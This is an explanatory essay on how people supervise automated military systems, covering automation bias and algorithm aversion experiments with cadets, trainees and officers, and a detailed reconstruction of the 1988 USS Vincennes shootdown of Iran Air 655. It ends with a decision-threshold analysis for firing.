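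A machine tends to hand over control when conditions are unusual, so the person needs more skill and a lighter workload than normal, and often has neither. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, so the operator faces the problem suddenly.

Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Where shutting down is simple and does little harm, she recommended shutting down. Holding fire is easier for an air-defence crew than landing an aircraft is for a pilot, but during a real attack it may let a missile through. The crew has to tell a real attack from a false alarm in the same few seconds, so the Patriot cases of 2003 are hard to dismiss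 as simple carelessness.

### Supervising several drones at once

Armed forces hope to have one person supervise several machines, which makes each part of the problem harder. According to *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality table for controlling drones, operators of larger fleets must keep switching between single drones and the whole mission, which can increase workload and reduce awareness. Researchers use a measure called "fan-out" to estimate how many drones one person can handle. In its simplest form, it is the time a drone can work usefully on one instruction divided by the time the operator needs to give that instruction. If a drone works for 60 seconds on an instruction that takes 12 seconds to give, one person can run five drones. But giving those instructions fills the operator's whole minute, leaving no time to notice that a drone is doing something wrong.

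In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and researchers at Cranfield University to monitor a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone. The vehicle travelled by itself for about ten seconds, and then up to three others converged on it at 15 metres per second from about 50 metres away, so they would reach a hovering drone in little more than three seconds. These hazards could come from 8 positions around the ground vehicle, and from 14 positions at three heights around the drone.

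People reported lower awareness and a higher workload with the drone. They felt that the scene demanded more of their attention and that they understood less of what was going on, but not that they had less attention to give. In some trials they wore a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was. Whether the screens were on or dark, the vest raised their awareness ratings above those for screens alone without adding to their workload.

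These are people's ratings of their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the scale they used follows confidence more closely than accurate knowledge. A person with dark screens and a buzzing vest might feel well informed without knowing much about the scene. The drone trials also had more possible hazards, which may have made them harder, rather than flight itself. Each person watched one vehicle, for seconds at a time, so the experiment did not test how well people sustain attention over a long watch or divide it across a fleet.

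Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) used a more direct measure in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*. While a pilot controlled increasing numbers of drones, they asked the pilot where particular drones were and timed how long the pilot's gaze took to respond. Aerospace America reports that operators in NASA simulations consistently said they could not monitor several aircraft at once, and would need automation to handle the routine work so that they could deal with emergencies. But the number of aircraft may not be the best guide to the difficulty, since Urban Air Mobility News reports research in which the need to communicate affected operators' performance more than the number of drones did.

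### Why a human check is not independent

Adding a person to check a machine helps much less once that person stops checking closely, though organisations often assume that two checks are much better than one. In an invented example, a system labels 1,000 radar tracks and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 50 errors. An attentive operator catches 80% of the errors and lets 10 through. After several quiet months, the same operator still signs off the labels but relies on the system more and catches only 20% of the errors. Now 40 get through, compared with 50 if there were no operator at all.

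A planner who multiplies a 5% machine error rate by a 20% human miss rate gets a 1% rate of uncaught errors. The multiplication is valid only if the person misses 20% of the machine's actual errors while working beside that machine. A miss rate from a test in which the person worked alone, or expected frequent mistakes, may be much too low, because the rate depends partly on how reliable the machine has been.

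Improving the machine can therefore have a disappointing result. The table extends the invented example to better systems.

| Machine's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Get through if the person catches 80% | Get through if the person catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 2% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 8 |

If engineers cut a machine's error rate from 5% to 2% and the operator's catch rate falls from 80% to 20% as a result, the number of errors that get through rises from 10 to 16 per 1,000 cases. If the error rate falls to 1%, only 8 get through, even with the inattentive operator. So complacency can cancel an improvement in a machine, but a large enough improvement will outweigh it. The example leaves out the errors an operator adds by overruling a machine that was right.

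The operator's errors can depend on the machine's even if the operator never relaxes, because the cases a machine gets wrong may also be hard for a person. Suppose that 30 of the machine's 50 errors involve poor radar returns, where a diligent operator catches only 30%, and the other 20 are clear cases, where the operator catches 80%. The operator catches 9 of the first group and 16 of the second, and misses the other 25. A planner who had tested the operator only on clear cases would have expected 10 misses. The operator may also have no information except what the machine supplies, and then even a diligent operator has little basis for catching its errors.

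When a model omits a hazard, the operator has nothing on the screen to question, as there would be with a wrong label. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) discusses AI models that fail to report a hazard because it lies outside their assigned task. For example, a model looking for vehicles might leave out an unexpected group of people. The paper adds that a person who trusts the model is then the least equipped to notice the omission.

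Bainbridge thought that it was in some cases an "impossible task" for a person to check a computer that makes better decisions. If a computer can apply its rules faster and to more factors than a person can, the person cannot check in real time that it has applied them correctly, and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should decide which results are acceptable. This objection is strong for an interception that takes seconds, but weaker when the person knows something that the computer does not, for example that a friendly aircraft has just reported a broken radio. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI, and adds that people now also have trouble understanding how the systems work and what their limits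 are.

### When automation does free attention

The case for automation is that it relieves people of routine work so that they can think about what matters, and there is good evidence for this. Onnasch and colleagues found that automation generally reduces workload. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots controlled a single, simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Automation may therefore help an overloaded person much more than one with little to do.

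How people use the extra attention depends on the situation. In another study Bainbridge cites, pilots on autopilot reported planning in less depth when environmental conditions were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. They reported planning more during an aircraft emergency, when the autopilot helped by flying the plane while they thought about a different problem.

Operators have to check a machine to catch its errors, but checking uses up some of the attention the machine saves, or all of it if they check everything. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Automation therefore frees attention most safely when the machine's work needs little checking or its failures are obvious without checking. Holding a drone at a set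 height may meet this condition, since a falling drone is hard to miss. Labelling a track as hostile does not, because an operator can't tell from the label alone whether it is wrong.

The operator also has to know which tasks the machine is doing, or each may leave a task to the other. And people do not always hand over work when they are busiest. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators let the computer assign most of the tasks when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Johnson expects the opposite, that people defer more as work becomes more demanding. The 1993 flight simulation fits his view better, since people neglected the automated task only when they had other work. The two findings may differ because people under pressure leave a task to a machine they trust and take it back from one they doubt.

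## When do people follow wrong machine advice or reject right advice?

People can misjudge a machine's advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, as when an air-defence operator accepts a "hostile" label on an airliner without checking the flight schedule. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is the better guide, as when an operator dismisses a correct "friendly" label out of a general dislike of computers.

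Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, such as by firing at a mislabelled airliner. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for instance when a missile appears on the raw radar picture but the software doesn't mark it. Complacency can lead to either kind of error.

The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, and reducing one may worsen the other. Suppose a system labels 100 tracks and gets 90 right, and an operator accepts 80% of the labels but cannot tell right ones from wrong ones. On average, the operator accepts 8 of the 10 wrong labels and rejects 18 of the 90 right ones. If a commander then orders more scepticism and the operator accepts only half the labels, the operator accepts 5 wrong labels and rejects 45 right ones on average. Only an operator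 who can tell which labels are wrong can reduce both errors. A researcher who records only how often people follow advice therefore cannot tell whether they are using it well.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that the operator was biased. If a machine is right 95% of the time and the operator has no other information, following it is the best policy, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

### Where the two ideas come from

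*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on automation bias. People who used an imperfect decision aid made both omission and commission errors because they let the aid replace their own search for information. *Automation*, a report from the same line of research, compares how people handled identical events with and without an aid. Having the aid caused the omission errors, but people with the aid did modestly better on events where it worked properly. Whether it helped overall therefore depended on how often it failed.

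Professional pilots make these errors too. In a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots who described their decisions afterwards tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but which had not been there. An investigator who relies on a crew's memory may therefore wrongly conclude that the crew checked the machine.

The term "algorithm aversion" came later, in 2015, when Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published experiments in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than a human forecaster. Research on automation bias and research on algorithm aversion developed largely separately, and writers on military AI have worried much more about automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, whose experiment is described below, argue that aversion can do as much harm. They consider the *Vincennes* case an example, because the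 crew rejected correct information from the Aegis system.

### The aircraft test in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how ordinary people use advice in a simple military task. In 2022, they surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each person used a guide to wing and tail shapes to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

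Everyone began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. People had ten or seven seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly obscured. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed team member, and could then keep or change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things: whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right or wrong. This gave eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

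Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. Their reasoning drew on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. Someone who knows nothing about AI may be wary of it, while someone who knows a little may have heard about its successes but not its failures. An expert should know when to check the AI's advice. To test this, they combined scores for each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index.

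After allowing for other differences between people, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that those with the lowest background scores switched their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. As expected, the figure rose to 25% for people with more background, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. For familiarity alone, the rise was larger, from 19% to 29%, followed by a fall to 22%.

These figures count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they show that people with some background in AI relied on it more, but not that those people made more mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn came closer to measuring judgement by looking at whether people who had done badly during practice corrected a mistake or created one when they switched on the AI's advice. The share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% among people with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the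 most.

The top of the curve is also less certain than the rest. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions in the AI knowledge quiz correctly, so the study had few real experts. Horowitz and Kahn could not assign people a level of AI knowledge at random, so people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they treat any advice.

Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, while those with a perfect score did so 18% of the time. This makes sense, because people who cannot do a task have more reason to take advice. The average person got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. "Bias" may be the wrong word for such a person's deference to an AI they have been told was extensively tested.

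When the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, people switched their answers most often for the human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to be better than an unfinished analyst. People with little general trust in AI paid less attention to how much it had been tested, so telling a sceptical crew about a system's test record may not persuade them.

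### West Point cadets and the young public

Soldiers might respond to machine advice differently from the public, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might be more willing to hand decisions to a machine, but military training might also teach them to use one carefully.

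In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed the aircraft test for a small amount of course credit. All 529 students in a compulsory international relations course had been invited. The comparison group was the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis focused on the easier rounds, in which a person could work out the right answer from the picture.

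| Measure | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 236 | 702 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted probability when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier AI trials | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

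The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public by either measure. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model of 870 trials, from both groups, in which the advice was wrong. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The second pair is about double the first because roughly half of the advice was wrong. The second pair is more useful to a commander who wants to know what will happen when a machine makes a mistake.

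The cadets also paid more attention than the young public to how much testing an adviser had undergone. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The young public switched at almost the same rate whatever the description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust is better *calibrated*, meaning it matches how reliable the machine is in the conditions at hand. But the cadets matched their trust to what they had read about the advisers, and the "tested" ones were no more accurate than the others because the researchers had set right and wrong advice at random.

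### Were the cadets really as averse as the public?

In the published figures, cadets and the public rejected right advice about equally often, and both groups did this much more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice. That conclusion is doubtful because of how they counted rejections.

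A person was counted as following advice only if they switched to it. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. The count therefore seems to include all of these trials, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", saw that the AI also said "friendly" and kept the answer would count as having rejected right advice.

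If the advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, the 229 "rejections" make up more than four-fifths of those trials. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of these "rejections" they probably agreed with the advice.

This also affects the comparison between the cadets and the public. The public did much worse during practice and probably started with more wrong answers, which gave them more right advice to reject. If the cadets kept their lead in the timed rounds, the equal totals would mean that they rejected right advice that contradicted them more often than the public did. The same reasoning strengthens the result on automation bias, because wrong advice can mislead only people who start with the right answer. The cadets probably started with the right answer more often, yet they followed wrong advice less.

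Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of a system from general confidence in one's first answer. A cadet who refuses to switch answers may be confident in the first one rather than distrustful of the algorithm.

### From a survey to a crew in combat

The result on wrong advice is encouraging, but it is not clear why the cadets did better. They scored higher than the public on every measure of AI background, and West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. Yet in the model of the 870 trials, neither AI background nor practice score had a detectable effect after the researchers controlled for whether a participant was a cadet. Other differences may matter more, such as how West Point selects cadets, how seriously they take a military task or what they learn about making decisions in general. The experiment did not test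 anyone before and after training, so it cannot show that training made the difference.

The three years between the surveys are another possible cause. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by May 2025 many people had seen an AI give a confident wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. The unchanged task shows that people in 2022 could do it as well as people in 2025, but they may not have been equally ready to accept an AI's advice. The groups also differed in nationality, since the cadets were at an American academy and the public sample came from nine countries.

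The experiment could measure only commission errors. People always gave a first answer and then received advice, or received none and moved on, so nobody had the chance to miss something the machine had failed to report. Good results on commission errors may not carry over to omission errors. In another study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The cadets' results are therefore little evidence of whether they would notice an aircraft that never appeared on the display.

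The test also used cadets rather than serving operators. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services. A serving air-defence operator might do better than a cadet because of long practice, or worse because of habits formed on a system that nearly always works.

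The time limits put some pressure on the cadets, but they were not tired, afraid or in danger, their wrong answers did not kill anyone, and no superior was waiting for an answer. The advice was also unusually bad, and people would soon stop using a real system that was wrong half the time. A very reliable system gives its users little reason to check it. Ten short rounds cannot reproduce the effect of a year of correct labels, which may be the stronger cause of automation bias in service.

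Kahn and colleagues add that an armed force can build over-reliance into its procedures. If it orders operators to accept a system's labels, even operators with well-calibrated trust will act on the system's mistakes. A test of individual judgement would not reveal that problem.

### When soldiers can see the target themselves

An Australian experiment came closer to an actual decision to fire. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person appeared carrying a rifle or a camera, or a gun or a phone. They could move a crosshair and click to shoot, but their orders allowed them to shoot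 only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Some clips had on-screen labels, some right and some wrong, like those of a commercial system that recognises objects. Neither kind of label had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the correct decision. The trainees seem to have relied on what they saw for themselves rather than on the labels.

Correct labels could have helped a great deal, because the trainees made many mistakes. In the clips with a rifle or a camera, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera, and they often shot someone who was unarmed. The published coefficients for the sharper video imply about nine correct decisions in ten with the rifle, but only about three in ten with the camera. Ignoring the labels did no harm when they were wrong, but it also meant that trainees missed correct labels that could have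 helped them recognize the camera.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that some trainees may have disregarded all the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. They also suggest that people may prefer what they see to a machine's output. With only 81 trainees, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The longer report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in their own senses.

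That condition rarely holds for an air-defence crew, which sees a symbol and some numbers instead of an aircraft. Unlike the gunner, who can compare the label with the picture, the crew may have nothing to check it against. The Australian result therefore applies more to a soldier with a camera feed than to a Patriot operator.

### Strike decisions by Israeli personnel

The largest military experiment so far concerns the targeting cell, where people have more time. For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), the law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments.

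*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

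This is good evidence that soldiers don't always defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they were wrong not to. Approving fewer strikes on an AI's advice than on intelligence from officers is an error only if the AI's advice deserved as much trust. A commander can ask an officer where a report came from, and may reasonably want the same information from a machine. The effect of extra detail fits this explanation, since people who disliked algorithms would probably have kept their doubts even with the extra detail.

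Comparing how often people accept advice from two sources also cannot show whether they accept too much from both. Suppose a group approves 90% of strikes that human officers recommend and 80% of those that an AI recommends. The group is more sceptical of the AI, but it may still approve many strikes that closer checking would have stopped. To find out, researchers would have to include recommendations they knew to be wrong, as in the aircraft test, and count how many people caught them.

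The stakes may help explain why the results differ from the usual fears. A person who must approve deaths in a particular building has a strong reason to hesitate, while an operator sorting hundreds of tracks has less reason to stop at any one of them, even though a wrong label can also kill. The caution people show over a single strike may not last through a long list of tracks.

### What senior officers say they trust

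Other researchers ask officers about their trust instead of watching them use advice. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) describes the survey as a *conjoint experiment*, in which people rate invented cases whose features vary at random, so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer rated nine versions of a new AI technology in a large war. The versions differed in features such as the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, who regulated it, and how many civilians died.

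Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust. On a scale from 0 for strong distrust to 1 for strong trust, the average rating fell to 0.47 in the cases with the most deaths. The average was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Systems that shared control with a human averaged 0.68, compared with 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, and officers particularly distrusted autonomous systems that carried out strikes. Officers trusted a system more if it was subject to international regulation, but whether adversaries also used it made no clear difference.

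Lushenko argues that these results contradict the idea that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The officers did respond to sensible considerations, and in *Trust but verify* (2024) he reports that service members question the merits of human-machine teaming. But most average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so the officers leaned towards trust in most cases. They also knew how many people each system had killed and saved, information an operator lacks when deciding whether to accept a label.

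The officers in the survey read about a new technology used by US Army forces in a large war and received no advice on strategy, yet he presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions. He thinks similar considerations would apply at the tactical level, which is plausible but untested. He also acknowledges that the officers answered without the pressure of a crisis.

How much people say they trust a machine does not reliably predict how they will behave. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. An officer's doubts will not prevent a commission error if the officer approves the system anyway and the crew using it lacks the time or information to check its advice.

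## How do stress and expectation distort friend-or-foe decisions?

The people in those experiments were safe when they judged a machine's advice, but an air-defence crew may have to identify an aircraft while its ship is under fire. Fear and haste affect which information the crew notices. In 1959, the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued from a review of experiments that strong emotion reduces the range of cues a person uses. This can help with a simple task, because the person ignores distractions, but it does harm when the task requires combining several cues. An operator watching an aircraft's range decrease may stop looking at its altitude, which might show that it is an airliner climbing away from an airport.

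An early label can also distort how people read later data. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that fits a belief and to explain away evidence that doesn't. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, and tested only sets such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three rising numbers, so those tests could not reveal the mistake. Similarly, an aircraft flying towards a ship could be an attacker or an airliner whose route crosses the ship, so its course alone can't confirm the label "attacker".

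Labels spread through a crew as well. When one operator announces a fighter over the intercom, the others expect to see a fighter on their own displays, and their agreement sounds like confirmation. A captain who hears four operators agree cannot easily tell whether all four checked or three just repeated the first.

### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

Stress and expectation may have contributed when the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the system that connected the ship's radar, computers and missiles.

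The crew of the *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an attack. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the US frigate *Stark*. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. In the previous month, US ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio; 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. That morning, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter, and the ship was fighting them from 10:13 local time.

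At 10:17, the airliner took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, and the ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. The airliner answered IFF queries with code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track from Iran. At 10:18, the identification supervisor checked an airline schedule but did not recognise the flight.

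At 10:19, the crew began to warn the aircraft on a military distress frequency, and a minute later on the international one. At about 10:20, the identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply, which is a military signal, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator tagged the track as an F-14 on a large screen, and the crew told headquarters that a fighter was approaching. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center, where the crew was following the battle.

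At 10:21, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the ship announced that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned back. Headquarters, which had no usable live data for checking the identification, agreed but asked for a warning first. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged this by raising a hand. When the aircraft reached 20 miles at 10:22, Rogers held fire because nobody had detected the electronic signals a fighter might give off.

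Rogers heard correct ranges and altitudes until about 10:23:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a junior operator who passed on track data, began to report wrongly that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles reached the airliner 38 seconds later, eight miles from the ship, and killed all 290 people on board.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

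| | Aegis tapes and reconstruction | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | A brief Mode II, code 1100; Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily to 13,500 feet | Descending; about 7,800 feet around the time of firing |
| Speed near firing | About 380 knots | About 445 knots and increasing |
| Position | Inside its airway, just over three miles from the centre line | Leaving the airway and turning to attack |

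The Mode II reply was probably real but came from a different aircraft, and the false label seems to have started when the identification supervisor matched it to the airliner's track. The supervisor's separate IFF display queried a set distance from the ship and did not automatically follow the selected track. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the display kept querying the airfield after the airliner had left. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground could have answered.

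The altitude of 7,800 feet was also real, since the airliner passed through it while falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Several operators later remembered it as the airliner's altitude at or shortly before firing.

A mix-up of track numbers may explain the high speed the crew reported. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match another ship's number. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the *Vincennes* briefly called up that track. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the reported speed. Fogarty concluded that the data link had not mixed up the two aircraft, but anyone who called up the old number could still have seen the wrong aircraft's speed.

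The Pentagon repeated the crew's version in its first public account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Did Aegis identify the aircraft as civilian?

Kahn and colleagues count the case as algorithm aversion because, they write, Aegis "correctly identified" a civilian airliner. The investigation does not support that claim. In his review of Fogarty's findings, Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* explains that Aegis operators either label each track themselves or switch on preset rules that do it for them. On 3 July, people entered both the "assumed enemy"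 label and the F-14 label. The automatic identification rule that Fogarty describes applied only to objects flying faster than 1,150 knots. The crew therefore did not reject a correct identification by Aegis, because Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner.

The crew neglected Aegis's measurements, which is different from rejecting its advice. Aegis measured a steady climb, which fitted an airliner much better than a diving fighter, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had an altitude read-out on his own console but relied on what colleagues told him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

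### Scenario fulfilment and its critics

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person unconsciously distorts information to fit an expected story. Under this explanation, the tactical information coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, expected it to dive, and so reported a dive. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought this was the most reasonable explanation, because the coordinator's display would have shown the aircraft climbing.

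The evidence for this concept is indirect. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and they said only that the concept could apply. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation also raised the simpler possibility that the coordinator swapped range and altitude, or called out only ranges and listeners mistook them for altitudes. The range was falling from 15 miles towards 9 while the altitude was rising past 11,000 feet, so someone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" could have thought the aircraft was descending. Expectation may still have played a part, since a listener who thought the aircraft was an airliner would have had more reason to question the numbers. The Navy's later research on tactical decisions under stress found both kinds of error. People confused track numbers and flight data, and they kept their first assessment of a threat despite new information.

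Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been "pivotal". Crowe thought it probably did not settle the decision, since the first report came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. He also thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would still have been "assumed enemy". If Crowe was right, the most damaging early label came from the standing order about tracks from Iran rather than from anyone's judgment under stress. Crist said he would have that order corrected.

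In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, Rochlin (1990) accepts that stress contributed but calls it "in no way explanatory". He complains that the Navy asked whether the captain had acted reasonably on the information he had, when it should have asked why that information was so wrong. Five psychologists who testified to Congress in October 1988 likewise warned against treating "operator error" as a sufficient explanation.

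Much of the evidence for this criticism comes from Fogarty's own findings. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to read it from a small display of numbers. One screen showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so an aircraft three miles from the centre could appear to have left it. In *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?*, Shuger adds that nobody had posted the airline schedule on the status boards, so a crew member had to search through hundreds of pages. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* as one of four cases to argue that military accidents can result from poor links between a system's users and its software developers.

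Rogers's crew assignments also made errors harder to catch. He had the trusted officer beside him coordinate air defence while also talking to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over the usual coordinator's post. Crist concluded that this removed a double check on the information reaching the captain. In the last minute or so, the less experienced officer pressed "Engage" four times when the system was asking for a choice of weapon.

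Rochlin compares the *Vincennes* with the *Sides*, a frigate with simpler equipment whose captain judged the same aircraft harmless shortly before the *Vincennes* fired. The ships' situations differed, although Rochlin claims they were in "precisely the same circumstances". The airliner was flying towards the *Vincennes* and would pass the *Sides* at a distance, and the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats. The comparison still shows that people could interpret the data correctly at the time. Even on the *Sides*, though, operators who recognised a regular Iranian flight said they had told an officer, who did not remember being told.

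Scenario fulfilment and poor design are compatible explanations, because an expectation has more influence when the number that would correct it is on a small display that nobody is looking at.

### How sure should a crew be before it fires?

A crew can rarely be certain, so it needs to know how much doubt is acceptable. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is hostile, *F* the cost of killing a friend (or a neutral, such as an airliner), and *H* the cost of sparing an attacker. Firing does harm if the contact is friendly, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding fire does harm if the contact is hostile, so its expected cost is *pH*. Firing is the better choice when

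(1 − *p*)*F* < *pH*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *H*), so the crew should fire only if

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *H*).

If killing a friend and sparing an attacker are equally bad, the crew should fire only when the chance that the contact is hostile is above 50%. If killing a friend is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. If sparing an attacker is nine times as bad, it falls to 10%.

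Fear can make people confuse the two sides of this comparison. The memory of the *Stark* might be a good reason to set a high *H*, and so accept a lower threshold, but it does not make a particular aircraft more likely to be hostile. A crew that also raises its estimate of *p* because it fears being hit counts that fear twice, in the threshold and in the probability.

The rule assumes that the crew must choose at once, that a shot always kills, and that an attacker who is spared always does the full harm. If an attacker might miss, *H* should be the average harm. A crew can also wait for more information, as Rogers did at 20 miles, but waiting is risky. His ship's defensive missiles became less effective once an aircraft was within ten miles.

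### What silence on IFF means

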